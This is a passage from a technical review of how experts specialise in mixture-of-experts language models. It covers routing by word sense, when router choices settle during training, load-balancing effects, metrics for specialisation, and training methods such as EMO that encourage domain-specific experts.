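Words with several senses offer a simple test, because the token stays the same while the meaning changes. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) applies this test to "bank" in a model with 1,024 experts per layer. The sets of experts chosen for "bank" after "muddy river" and after "The central" overlapped by only 14% at the first two routing steps. Overlap here is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of four experts with one in common would overlap by 14%. The result rules out routing by token alone in this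 model. But the two phrases differ in more than the sense of "bank", so showing that meaning made the difference would also require comparing uses of a word in the same sense in different sentences.

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) uses a better source of pairs, Word-in-Context, in which two sentences use a word in either the same sense or different senses. It compares how many experts the pairs share in DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, accounting for the overlap expected by chance, which averages half an expert for Mixtral 8x7B because that model picks 2 of 8. The paper concludes that experts do specialise by meaning. It also reports that R1 tends to use similar experts for tokens in the same pattern of reasoning. A simple count of tokens does not show this, because the experts that R1 most often uses for "Wait" also process "microscope" and "crystal".

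Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose in *RouterInterp* that routing can be meaningful even when experts match no single subject, because each expert handles several unrelated "micro-domains", such as a narrow topic or a grammatical construction. A linear router allows this. If chess and Latin lie along perpendicular directions of length 1, a router row of length 1 that points halfway between them scores 0.71 on each, so one expert can receive both. Lasy and colleagues argue that unrelated topics can share an expert for the same reason that rare concepts can share neurons in superposition, and that load balancing over small batches also pushes related topics into different experts.

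Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoder latents to predict which experts gpt-oss-20b would choose. The latents were far more accurate predictors than token statistics, with an F1 of 0.73 averaged over experts. This is strong evidence that interpretable features determine much of the routing. They then took the 20 latents most useful for predicting each expert's selection and grouped short descriptions of all the latents into about 50 clusters by meaning.

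If each expert had a single subject, its 20 latents should all fall in one cluster, whereas random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 clusters. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so the latents are more related than chance would make them but far too varied for one subject. However, the test is somewhat biased against finding subject experts, because a subject such as programming could easily occupy several of the 50 clusters, making a real programming expert look mixed.

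Descriptions of experts improved when they allowed for this mixture. Lasy and colleagues wrote explanations that combined several features and tested whether a language model could use them to predict when each expert would be active. On gpt-oss-20b, these explanations scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for explanations based on the tokens each expert receives. On OLMoE, they scored 0.60. People can therefore partly understand the routing even where no single subject describes an expert.

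### What each view predicts as experts multiply

If experts follow hidden-state geometry, adding more of them would divide the space of hidden states into finer regions, but those regions would match subjects only where the model already arranges its hidden states by subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick do not expect such a match unless developers add a training objective for it. Adding experts alone would then do little to make them easier to name by subject, and two models with the same number of experts could differ considerably in this respect.

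If the standing-committee account is right, the core should stay at a few experts per layer and keep its share of the routing weight as experts are added. The new experts would join the periphery, and any growth in specialisation would occur there. The figures for OLMoE and Qwen3 are consistent with this, but a fair test would need to measure routing at every token, not just the last.

Lasy and colleagues expect experts to mix unrelated topics as long as micro-domains outnumber experts. Adding experts should therefore leave each with fewer topics, and possibly just one once there are as many experts as micro-domains. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and gpt-oss-20b has 32, yet their experts span nearly the same number of clusters. This comparison is a poor test of the prediction, because the models differ in many other ways and 64 may still be far below the number of micro-domains.

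Researchers could test these predictions by freezing the rest of a trained model and replacing one expert layer with versions that have 32, 128 and 512 experts. Every version would receive the same hidden states, with the same geometry. Researchers could then compare the larger versions with random divisions of those hidden states into as many parts as there are experts. If each expert covered fewer clusters of meaning than a random part did, adding experts would be making routing more meaningful. If not, it would only be cutting the same space into smaller pieces.

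## When specialisation forms during training and whether it keeps sharpening

Most measurements so far come from finished models, so they show how experts divide the work but not when the division appeared. If training fixes each expert's role in the first few percent of a run, longer training will do little to sharpen the roles or undo any overlap. If roles keep changing, the plateaus in short experiments may not last.

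Researchers can study when specialisation forms if developers release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Much of the evidence comes from OLMoE because its developers released a checkpoint for every 5,000 training steps.

### How early the router settles

The usual measure is router saturation, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced with OLMoE. It compares the experts that a checkpoint picks for each token with the experts that the finished model picks for the same token:

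saturation(t) = average over tokens of |Eₜ ∩ E_final| / k

Eₜ is the set of k experts that checkpoint t selects, E_final is the set that the finished model selects, and the bars denote the number of experts in both. If the two sets of eight share five experts, saturation for that token is 62.5%. Two unrelated routers would agree on about k/N of their choices by chance, which is 12.5% for OLMoE.

On a sample of web text, saturation in OLMoE reached up to about 60% after 20 billion tokens and up to about 80% at 40% of pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the 20-billion-token checkpoint as 1% of pretraining, but it is closer to 0.4% of the full 5.1 trillion tokens. Much of the final routing was therefore in place very early in training.

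Their conclusion that the model already uses the same eight experts for given text as it will at the end is too strong. A saturation of 60% means that just under five of the eight match, and "up to" means these figures are maximums, not averages. Even at 80%, the rest of training still replaces one or two of the eight experts for a typical token.

Routing settled sooner in later layers, and much more slowly in the first layer than in any other. Muennighoff and colleagues connect this with the design of DeepSeekMoE, in which Dai and colleagues used no experts in the first layer because its load took longer to balance. While a layer's routing is still changing, one expert can suddenly receive far more tokens than before.

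Smaller models show a similar pattern. In *On DeepSeekMoE*, Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 158 million and 679 million parameters, each with 66 experts per layer. Some versions activated 8 routed experts, others 6 routed and 2 shared experts. After 5% of training, up to about 60% of the router's choices matched its final ones. Later layers again settled first and the first layer last, though the gap between layers was smaller in the models with shared experts.

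Nguyen and colleagues also compared two ways of turning scores into weights. Softmax makes the experts compete directly, while a normalised sigmoid maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1, then rescales the results to sum to one. Routers settled sooner with the sigmoid, but perplexity barely differed in the small models without shared experts, at 13.63 with softmax and 13.61 with the sigmoid.

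The third set of measurements comes from *FLAME-MoE* (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025), a fully open family of models with 64 experts per layer. By the midpoint of training, over 70% of routing choices in most layers of the largest model matched those of the finished model. Routing generally stabilised faster in deeper layers, and it stabilised more slowly in larger models, especially in their early layers.

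The results disagree about the highest-ranked expert. In OLMoE, the identity of the top expert settled more slowly than the set of eight, but in FLAME-MoE, Kang and colleagues found higher agreement when they counted fewer of the top choices. The top expert has the largest weight, so if it is still changing while the set of eight stays the same, the saturation figure may understate how much the layer's output is changing.

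### Settled compared with what?

Saturation always reaches 100% at the end of a run because it measures how closely each checkpoint's routing matches the final checkpoint's. Even a router that drifted steadily and never settled would show rising saturation. Developers also usually reduce the learning rate towards the end, which slows all changes to the model.

How settled a router looks partway through training can depend heavily on how long training continues. The largest FLAME-MoE model was trained on 23 billion tokens in total, and its router looked more than 70% settled at the midpoint, after about 12 billion. OLMoE's router looked at most 60% settled at its first measured checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, and its training continued for another five trillion. The models differ in other ways, but the simplest explanation is that OLMoE's router had much more training left in which to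 change. If the FLAME-MoE model had been trained for as long, its router at 12 billion tokens might have looked much less settled.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the router change rate, which is the share of expert choices that differ between one checkpoint and the next. This measure does not depend on the end of the run. It was lower in later layers and with the sigmoid, which fits the saturation results. But the first layer, which was very slow to reach its final choices, changed only slightly more between consecutive checkpoints than the other layers did.

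Nguyen's group takes this to mean that the first layer is stable even though it saturates slowly, but steady drift would look the same. A layer that keeps swapping the same two experts back and forth can have the same change rate as one that keeps replacing old experts with new ones, but only the drifting layer ends up far from where it began. A model's first layer may be closer to the drifting case.

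Routing may also be hard to change after pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE to follow instructions without a load-balancing loss and found that the pattern of expert use stayed about the same. They suggest this is because routing is determined early in training. But their evidence is about how many tokens each expert receives, which could stay the same even if two experts swapped many of their tokens.

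### Experts can change after the router settles

Saturation describes the decisions of the routers, which are a tiny part of the model. In a 3.14-billion-parameter model from *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (Omi, Sen and Farhadi, 2025), the routers hold 0.018% of the parameters. The experts hold most of the rest, and their weights can keep changing after token assignments have settled.

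For example, an expert might receive the same French words throughout training. Early on, it might only make common French endings more likely. Later it could learn how adjectives agree with nouns, or begin to store facts about French towns. Its saturation would stay at 100%, but its functional specialisation would have changed. Saturation can also drop while the model computes almost the same thing, if the router swaps two near-identical experts.

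To check whether specialisation kept sharpening, Kang and colleagues tracked individual tokens in the final layer of their largest model. For each expert, they took the two tokens with the highest vocabulary specialisation at the end of training and traced those scores back through earlier checkpoints. The scores generally rose for most experts, though some rose early and others fluctuated.

Choosing the tokens by their final scores makes part of this rise inevitable. Even if every score drifted up and down at random, the tokens with the highest final scores would mostly be ones that had recently risen, so their earlier scores would be lower on average. Choosing tokens at the first checkpoint would bias the result the other way. A fairer test would average specialisation over all tokens at every checkpoint, or choose the tokens on one body of text and at several different times. The upward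 trend may well be real, but these curves probably exaggerate it.

Co-activation, the chance that one expert is active given that another is, suffers less from this problem because Kang and colleagues searched for the highest value again at each checkpoint. In the last layer, the highest co-activation of any pair rose from 51% to 70% between the first tenth of training and the end. Chance would give about 10%. Shallower layers changed less, and most pairs of experts in every layer were rarely active together.

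In OLMoE, co-activation was also generally low, except in a few groups of two or three experts. Two of these experts were active together 60% of the time, and both handled connecting words such as "Then" and "Therefore".

Two identical experts that took turns would never be active together, so low co-activation is a doubtful sign of little redundancy, although Muennighoff and colleagues suggest it may be one. Experts that are often active together are not necessarily duplicates either, because each may supply a different part of an operation. The rise in co-activation in FLAME-MoE's last layer is more useful as evidence about fragmentation, because it shows that at least a few experts become more dependent on particular partners while the router's individual choices look increasingly settled.

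### A balance coefficient that rises and then falls

Mouzouni (2026), in *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, followed a different quantity through 20 checkpoints of OLMoE. The study treats tokens as if they were drivers choosing between roads, so that an expert becomes less attractive as more tokens choose it. In this model, expert i's share of the load, μᵢ, follows

μᵢ ∝ exp(qᵢ − γμᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the expert's average router score over a sample of text, and γ, the balance coefficient, is how strongly crowding counts against an expert. Mouzouni measures the scores and loads at each checkpoint and finds the γ that best fits them.

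For example, if two experts have average scores of 1 and 0, a softmax of the scores predicts that they will take 73% and 27% of the load. If they do, γ is 0. If they take 60% and 40% instead, γ has to be about 3 to explain the difference. A high γ therefore means that the load is more even than the average scores alone would predict.

The table shows some of the OLMoE checkpoints. The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest average score in a layer. The last column converts the study's entropy figures into an effective number of experts, as in the PEER results.

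| Training step | Tokens (approx.) | Balance coefficient | Spread of average scores | Effective experts (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21 billion | 13.7 | 4.10 | 46 |
| 35,000 | 146 billion | 36.0 | 2.78 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 420 billion | 27.2 | 2.41 | 56 |
| 400,000 | 1.7 trillion | 26.6 | 2.25 | 59 |
| 750,000 | 3.1 trillion | 15.9 | 2.19 | 59 |
| Final | 5.1 trillion | 8.5 | 2.24 | 57 |

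Mouzouni divides this history into three phases. First comes a surge, when the router learns to spread the load and the coefficient peaks at 36 to 39. The experts then specialise during a stable period. In the final phase, relaxation, the router balances the load less evenly so that it can send tokens to better experts. If this account is correct, it would be good evidence that specialisation continues long after most routing choices have settled.

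But the calculation does not measure specialisation. The claim that experts specialise during the stable period rests on a slight fall in the spread of their average scores. A smaller spread means that no expert is much more popular than the rest across all text, which can be true of both specialists and generalists. If Python and poetry are equally common, an expert that handles only Python and one that handles only poetry could have identical average scores, but so could two experts that share every kind of text at random.

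The coefficient is also ambiguous, because a rise in γ could reflect stronger balancing, stronger specialisation or both. In the earlier example of two experts with average scores of 1 and 0, the first might score 1 on every token, while the second scores 3 on 40% of tokens and −2 on the rest. If each token goes to the higher-scoring expert, the load is 60% and 40%, and the fitted coefficient is again about 3. The load is more even than the averages predict because the second expert is a specialist, even though no balancing is involved.

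There are also practical reasons for caution. Each fit uses at most 50 short texts with 673 tokens in total. Only 12 of OLMoE's 16 layers show the early surge and only 10 show the later decline, and the coefficient never rises much above zero in the last four. For the finished model, the study's figures for separate groups of layers imply an average of about 18 rather than 8.5, which would mean a fall of half from the peak instead of three-quarters. The actual load hardly changed during the relaxation, going from 59 effective experts to 57.

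Mouzouni also found a peak in OpenMoE and presents it as a replication, but this peak came much later in training. OLMoE's coefficient peaked after about 3% of training. OpenMoE's was zero for the first 600 billion tokens, reached 35.6 at 1 trillion, when the run was about 90% complete, and had dropped to 27.3 at the end. The drop appears at only one checkpoint, so it is weak evidence for a final phase.

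In a test closer to specialisation, Mouzouni sorted tokens into four clusters by their router scores and fitted a separate softmax to each. The error in predicting the experts' loads on new text fell from 0.200 to 0.133, so an expert's popularity depends on the kind of token. Mouzouni ran this analysis only on the finished OLMoE. Repeating it at every checkpoint, which Mouzouni suggests as future work, would show whether the clusters' preferences become more different during training.

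### Why early roles reinforce themselves

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) explains why routing might settle early in terms of gradients, the signals that determine how training adjusts each weight.

Expert i's router score depends on the dot product wᵢ · x. Inside the expert, each hidden unit starts with a similar product, u · x, where u is the unit's own weight vector. The gradient of a dot product with respect to one vector is simply the other vector, so for this token:

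gradient for wᵢ = a · x

gradient for u = b · x

The numbers a and b depend on how the score and the unit affect the loss. Both updates therefore add or subtract a multiple of x. Over many tokens, the router's row and the expert's input weights each become a weighted sum of the hidden states the expert has processed. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

This could make a chance early assignment permanent. If an expert happens to receive some LaTeX early in training and is slightly useful for it, the router's row for that expert moves towards those hidden states, so similar tokens get higher scores and reach the expert more often. The expert's own units also become more responsive to them. The process doesn't guarantee a narrow role, since a and b can be negative and an expert can accumulate several unrelated kinds of token in the same way.

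The derivation also assumes that a token produces no gradient for the router rows of unselected experts. This holds when the softmax covers only the selected experts. OLMoE's softmax covers all 64 experts, so an unselected expert's score slightly affects the weights of the selected ones, and its row also gets some gradient.

Ahrac and colleagues checked whether coupling appears in real models by running OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,000 Wikipedia article titles. In all three, an expert's input units responded more strongly when its router score was higher. They then removed the part of each selected expert's input that lies along its router row, without changing the routing. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss between 1.6 and 54 times as much as removing a typical direction taken from the same experts' weights. The experts evidently rely on the direction the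 router uses to select tokens.

The correlation was already present in OLMoE at step 5,000. In a one-billion-parameter model that the team trained from scratch, it rose early in training and then partly declined. The decline would be expected if experts kept developing in ways that the router's single row cannot express, but it could equally mean that the router and the experts were becoming less aligned without any benefit. Coupling measures whether an expert responds strongly to the tokens it is sent, so an expert with ten unrelated jobs could score as high as an expert with one.

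The same team tested how much of routing is just grouping similar hidden states. They replaced the learned router with one that keeps a running average of the hidden states sent to each expert and routes each token to the experts whose averages it most resembles. Training perplexity rose only 2.6%, from 15.01 to 15.40, which supports the view that routing mostly follows hidden-state geometry. The extra loss was concentrated on rare tokens and tokens near the boundary between experts, with almost none on the most frequent tokens. What a learned router adds beyond grouping therefore seems to help most with unusual tokens, where one might hope to find specialists.

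### Does load balancing create early redundancy?

Ahrac and colleagues also argue that the standard load-balancing loss damages coupling. The loss depends on the scores of all the experts, so every token sends a gradient to every row of the router, and the rows pick up the direction that the hidden states share. In two models that started from the same weights, the average cosine similarity between rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the balancing loss, depending on the layer, and 0.13 to 0.32 with bias updates instead. The run with the balancing loss also had a loss term that penalises large scores, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

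A vector that all the rows share changes every expert's score equally, so it doesn't change the routing. The routing depends only on the differences between rows, which can be as informative as before even when the rows look alike. It therefore doesn't follow that more similar rows leave the router with less information for telling experts apart, as they believe. The perplexities, 15.09 with the balancing loss and 15.01 without it, are consistent with a small effect.

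Omi and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they compared what the experts output. They trained models with 32 experts per layer, 4 of them active, and ran every expert on the same tokens. Their measure of redundancy is the average cosine similarity between the outputs of all pairs of experts:

similarity = average over tokens and pairs (i, j) of cos(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x))

With the standard balancing loss, similarity between experts in the larger model rose fastest early in training and continued to rise at most later checkpoints. The paper's explanation is that a balancing loss forces the router to keep reshuffling tokens while the hidden states are still changing quickly, so many experts receive similar tokens and learn the same things. This fits the saturation results, in which routers change their choices most early in training.

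Another experiment replaced the balancing loss with a term that pushes the router's rows to be perpendicular and equally long. This is meant to preserve the angles between tokens, so that similar tokens get similar experts throughout training. In the larger model, the lowest similarity fell from 0.024 to 0.003 and perplexity fell from 8.52 to 8.30. The new method reached the old method's final loss with 36% fewer tokens.

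An average similarity as low as 0.024 can still hide duplicate experts. Thirty-two experts form 496 pairs, and the average would be 0.024 whether every pair overlapped very slightly or 12 pairs were exact copies and the outputs of all the others were perpendicular. The measure also includes each expert's output on tokens that the router would never send to it, as did the effective-rank measurements of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

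It is less clear whether balancing causes the overlap. Omi and colleagues show that experts are more alike under the standard balancing loss than under their own method. They also trained a model with no balancing, which collapsed onto fewer experts, but they stopped that run early and do not report how similar its experts were. The standard loss might therefore create redundancy, or their method might make experts unusually distinct. The practical implication for adding experts is similar in either case. Some of the overlap results from how developers train the router, and it begins to form before a short experiment would end.

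### How far the timelines agree

These studies cover very different lengths of training. The table counts shared experts in the expert totals.

| Training run | Experts per layer | Tokens | Length relative to OLMoE's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 64 | 5.1 trillion | 100% |
| OpenMoE (in Mouzouni) | 32 | 1.1 trillion | 21% |
| Larger model of Omi and colleagues | 32 | 79 billion | 1.5% |
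| Models of Ahrac and colleagues | 66 | 50 billion | 1.0% |
| Larger model of Nguyen and colleagues | 66 | 26 billion | 0.5% |
| Largest FLAME-MoE (Kang and colleagues) | 64 | 23 billion | 0.5% |

The studies agree most about early training. Within the first few tens of billions of tokens, more than half of the routing choices in the layers that settle fastest already match the final ones. Experts also start to respond to the tokens they receive, and their outputs begin to overlap where the balancing method allows it. In all three sets of models where researchers measured saturation, later layers reach their final routing before earlier ones.

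There is much less evidence about what happens afterwards. "Late in training" for the four shortest runs is still within the first 2% of OLMoE's run, so the growing token preferences and linked experts in FLAME-MoE might belong to the same early period as OLMoE's first checkpoints. For the remaining 98%, the main evidence is that OLMoE's routing was still changing at the 40% mark and that its balance coefficient fell. Neither shows that experts became more specialised in what they compute. OLMoE ended with clear domain preferences, but determining whether trillions of extra tokens sharpened them would require measuring their strength at each checkpoint.

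None of these studies trained otherwise identical models with different numbers of experts. The closest comparison is between OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, and OpenMoE, which has 32. OpenMoE's balance coefficient peaked much later, but it also activates 2 experts rather than OLMoE's 8, has expert layers only in every fourth block, and was trained on different data.

Expert count could affect when specialisation forms, depending on how developers raise it. Kimi K3 routes more sparsely than OLMoE, so it needs seven times as much text to give each routed expert the same number of tokens. If an expert must train on a certain number of tokens before it specialises, sparser routing should delay specialisation, but dividing the model into smaller experts while keeping the same fraction active should not.

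## Separating the effects of expert count, routing, training objective and model size

In almost every comparison so far between models with different expert counts, the models also differ in other ways that could explain the result, such as their training data or balancing method. Some of the measured differences in specialisation may not be real, because many specialisation scores change with N and k even when the experts' behaviour does not.

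### How scores move with N and k

Dividing an expert's selection rate in a domain by the chance rate, k/N, gives a ratio that equals 1 at chance in every model. The maximum ratio is N/k, so it can differ between models, because an expert's selection rate can't exceed 100%.

| Active experts | Model | Chance rate | Highest ratio to chance | Highest divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 4 | 1.39 |
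| 8 of 64 | OLMoE | 12.5% | 8 | 2.08 |
| 6 of 64 | DeepSeekMoE 16B | 9.4% | 10.7 | 2.37 |
| 8 of 128 | Qwen3 | 6.25% | 16 | 2.77 |
| 8 of 256 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 32 | 3.47 |
| 16 of 896 | Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 56 | 4.03 |

The last column is the ceiling for a common score based on entropy, which measures how far a domain's routing is from an equal split. If pᵢ is expert i's share of all the selections made on text from the domain, the score is

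S = Σ pᵢ log(N · pᵢ)

S is 0 when all the experts have equal shares. Each token goes to k different experts, so no share can exceed 1/k, and S is highest when every token goes to the same k experts. This maximum is log(N/k), which is nearly three times as high in Kimi K3 as in Mixtral.

Some studies divide entropy by its maximum, log N, to put all models on one scale. This can make equally selective models look different. Suppose every token in a domain goes to the same 2 of 8 experts. The entropy is log 2, which is 33% of log 8. Splitting each expert into four pieces that always fire together sends every token to the same 8 of 32 pieces, and the figure rises to 60%. The routing is as selective as before but appears much more even. S and the ratio to chance do not change.

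Small samples also inflate S more in models with sparser routing. On 100 tokens, random routing would typically give an S of about 0.02 in Mixtral and 0.3 in Kimi K3, because chance alone leaves some of K3's 896 experts with no tokens and others with several.

A more basic problem is that S does not distinguish experts that specialise in one subject from experts that are used heavily for every subject. For example, two layers might each have four experts, with one active per token, and process equal amounts of text about law and cooking. The first layer splits each subject evenly between experts 1 and 2. The second splits law evenly between experts 1 and 2, and cooking evenly between experts 3 and 4. S is 0.69 for both subjects in both layers, although only the second layer sends them to different experts.

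Mutual information, I, does tell the two layers apart. It measures how much a token's expert reveals about its domain, and it is 0 in the first layer and 0.69 in the second. The two measures are connected by a simple identity for equally common domains:

average S over the domains = S for all the text together + I

The first term on the right is general imbalance and the second is domain specialisation. With D equally common domains, mutual information can't exceed the lower of log D and log(N/k). If a study uses four domains or fewer, log D is the limit for every model in the table, so their scores are directly comparable on the same text. With nine domains, the limit would be 1.39 for Mixtral and 2.20 for Qwen3.

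### A testbed with known domains

Even a comparable score needs a standard of good specialisation. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) created one by training small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The standard model has a single expert layer with 32 experts, 4 of them active, so each language could have four experts to itself.

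A reference router partly enforces this division. A small classifier guesses each token's language without seeing its context. The half of the tokens that it classifies most confidently can go only to the four experts for their language, and the router chooses freely for the rest, such as digits and punctuation. This model had a lower loss than any model with a learned router. Forcing every token to follow its language gave a higher loss than learned routing, so complete domain specialisation was not the best arrangement, even with domains this distinct.

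Falke and colleagues measure specialisation as routing purity. For each expert, they find the language that supplies most of its tokens and calculate that language's share, then average the shares over all the experts. They count only the tokens that the classifier assigned confidently. Their measure of how evenly the model uses its experts is

utilisation = Σ min(fᵢ, 1/N)

where fᵢ is expert i's share of the load. If two experts take 75% and 25% of the load, utilisation is 0.5 + 0.25, or 75%.

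With eight equal domains, random routing gives a purity of about 12.5% whatever N and k are, but the maximum purity depends on both. A purity of 100% requires eight separate sets of k experts, so N/k must be at least 8. A layer like Mixtral's, with 2 of 8 experts active, could reach at most 50% if its load were spread evenly across experts.

The researchers trained 98 versions of the model with different kinds and strengths of balancing. When they balanced the load within each sequence of text, models could have high purity or high utilisation but not both. Balancing over more sequences, up to all 64 in a batch, reduced this trade-off. The choice among four balancing methods mattered much less than the number of sequences. These results agree with *Demons in the Detail* and extend it to a setting where the right domains are known.

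Limiting how many tokens an expert can process at once also made a large difference. Some systems set such a limit to keep processors busy, and the layer skips any tokens above it. When Falke and colleagues added these limits, the highest purity fell, and the best loss came from strong balancing within single sequences. Two models with the same experts and balancing loss could therefore specialise to different degrees because their token limits differ.

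In one set of experiments, Falke and colleagues changed granularity while holding total and active parameters constant. Their standard model has a granularity of 4. At a granularity of 8, the model would have 64 experts with 8 active, and at 16 it would have 128 with 16 active, so the active fraction stays at 12.5%. As the experts became finer, the model with the lowest loss had higher purity and lower utilisation. They conclude that an even load matters less when experts are small.

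This is one of the few controlled tests of finer experts that measures domain specialisation, and it gives some support to Dai and colleagues' view that small experts benefit from focus. But it found a shift in the best compromise between purity and utilisation, which does not show that finer experts become purer under the same balancing. The granularity-16 experiments also covered fewer settings, so the position of the best model is less certain.

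Purity in this testbed is also close to token-level specialisation. It counts only tokens whose language a classifier could recognise without context, and a router can separate Thai from Hebrew by their characters alone. Separating law from medicine in English is harder. The rank correlation between a combined purity and utilisation score and loss was −0.80 on the eight languages (higher scores went with lower loss), but only −0.28 when the researchers trained the same designs on an ordinary mix of data. They attribute the difference to noise and unequal domains at this small scale, but it could equally mean that separating languages is a poor guide to the specialisation that ordinary text requires.

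A larger test used models with 9.6 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 reduced the loss, with the largest gains on specialised text such as scientific papers and mathematics. Utilisation was about 96% in every version, so a more even load can't explain the gains. Greater specialisation is a reasonable explanation, but the test measured only loss, not purity.

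### Why Qwen3 scores as more specialised than DeepSeek-R1

More experts do not always mean more specialisation. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recorded which experts five finished models used on nine datasets from seven domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and code. Qwen3 scored higher for specialisation than DeepSeek-R1, although it has only 128 routed experts per layer to DeepSeek-R1's 256 and both activate 8.

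The routing specialisation score is S, averaged over layers. Domain isolation is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between one domain's pattern of expert use and those of the others. It is 0 if all domains use the experts identically and 1 if they have no experts in common. The table shows both scores averaged over the nine datasets and compares S with its ceiling, assuming natural logarithms.

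| Model | Experts (active) | Routing specialisation | Share of ceiling | Domain isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 128 (8) | 0.70 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 128 (8) | 0.79 | 28% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 128 (8) | 0.76 | 27% | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6 | 160 (8) | 0.34 | 11% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 256 (8) | 0.24 | 7% | 0.33 |

The different ceilings do not explain the gap between Qwen3 and R1, because R1 has the highest ceiling and adjusting for it makes the gap wider. General imbalance may explain part of the gap. If some of Qwen3's experts were busy on all text, they would raise its S but tend to lower its domain isolation, and the gap in domain isolation is much smaller. But Qwen3 scores higher on both measures, so it probably does separate these datasets more than R1 does.

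Expert count is only one of many possible causes. Qwen3's training balanced the load over the global batch, which encourages experts to develop domain preferences. DeepSeek's recipe, at least in V4, includes a weak penalty for imbalance within a single text, which would discourage such preferences. Qwen3 also has no shared experts, and it is still unclear how shared experts affect the specialisation of routed ones. The models' training data differ as well.

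The measurements also come from different texts. Wang, Lu and colleagues recorded routing on the tokens that each model generated, up to 1,024 per answer. A model that begins every answer with similar reasoning phrases would use similar experts across subjects, even if it used clearly different experts for those subjects on ordinary text.

The two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models show how much training could matter. They have the same architecture, but the Thinking version was trained to reason at length before answering. It has higher routing specialisation and lower domain isolation than the Instruct version, and the number of experts can't explain either difference because both models have the same number. A fair comparison between Qwen3 and R1 would run both models on the same text and compare mutual information.

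### Making a document share its experts

Developers can also ask for specialisation directly. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed the training of a model with 128 experts per layer so that all the tokens in a document had to share a pool of experts. Their reasoning was that a document usually has one subject, so its boundaries provide a hint about domains without anyone having to label them. For each document, a layer works as follows:

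1. The router scores the 127 routed experts for every token in the usual way. The remaining expert is shared.
2. The layer averages the router's probabilities over the whole document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
3. Each token selects its active experts from that pool.

The pool size d is random, from 8 experts to all 127. An earlier version fixed d at 32, and that model scored 36.6% on MMLU with a subset of 32 experts but only 33.6% with all of them, so the experts had become dependent on that pool size. The method also needs to balance load over many documents, because balancing over only a few would push each document's tokens towards experts outside its pool.

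Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on a trillion tokens. Both models have 14 billion parameters and use 1 billion of them for each token. The table shows their scores with all experts available.

| Test | Standard model | EMO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average) | 63.9 | 63.1 | −0.8 |
| Five tests with written answers (average) | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
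| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | +0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | −1.9 |

EMO is close to the standard model in quality but probably slightly worse. The paper describes the two as matching, but EMO did worse on all five rows in a pair of shorter runs with 130 billion tokens.

EMO's benefit appears when most experts are removed. For each subject in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the researchers used example questions to find the experts with the highest average router probability, then discarded the rest. With 32 of 128 experts left, the standard model lost over 10 percentage points and EMO lost about 1. With 16 left, the losses were about 15 and 3 points. EMO's MMLU score was 42.8% with all experts, 41.4% with 32 and 39.9% with 16. When the researchers kept experts at random instead, performance fell quickly towards chance, so EMO's results did not come from having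 interchangeable experts.

Routing also differed much more between domains in EMO than in the standard model. Across 24 kinds of web document, most pairs of domains had a cosine similarity above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. Grouping tokens by their routing produced groups that included prepositions and definite articles in the standard model, and health and medicine, news reporting, and American politics in EMO.

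Part of this change follows directly from the training rule. EMO requires tokens from the same document to use similar experts, so those tokens necessarily fall into similar groups. Different medical documents also tend to use the same pool of experts, which the rule does not require. The model learned this tendency, so it is better evidence of domain specialisation than the grouping within a document.

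Like the deletions from Monet, the subset tests show that a group of experts can handle a subject, but not that each expert has a clear role. EMO's subsets did worse than smaller models trained from scratch on MMLU's miscellaneous category, which has no single subject.

Wang, Bhagia and Min also took a standard model after a trillion tokens and trained it with document pools for only the last 50 billion. With 32 experts, this model scored 38.8% on MMLU, below EMO's 41.4% but well above the roughly 32% implied by the standard model's loss of over 10 points. A short period of training with a different objective can therefore reorganise experts considerably, even late in training, although router saturation suggests that ordinary training changes routing less and less.

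### Rewarding domains for using different experts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, used labels instead of document boundaries. In each training batch, they average the router's probabilities over all the text from each domain. An extra loss term then rewards the router when these averages differ:

L = average over pairs of domains of −log JS(pₐ, p_b)

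JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two averages. Herbst and colleagues used the same measure to compare experts' tokens. The logarithm makes the reward strongest for pairs of domains that still use nearly the same experts.

The paper also proves that the total variety in routing is the sum of the variety between domains and the variety within them. The variety between domains is the mutual information between domain and expert, calculated from the router's probabilities. Load balancing encourages variety of either kind, while the new term favours variety between domains.

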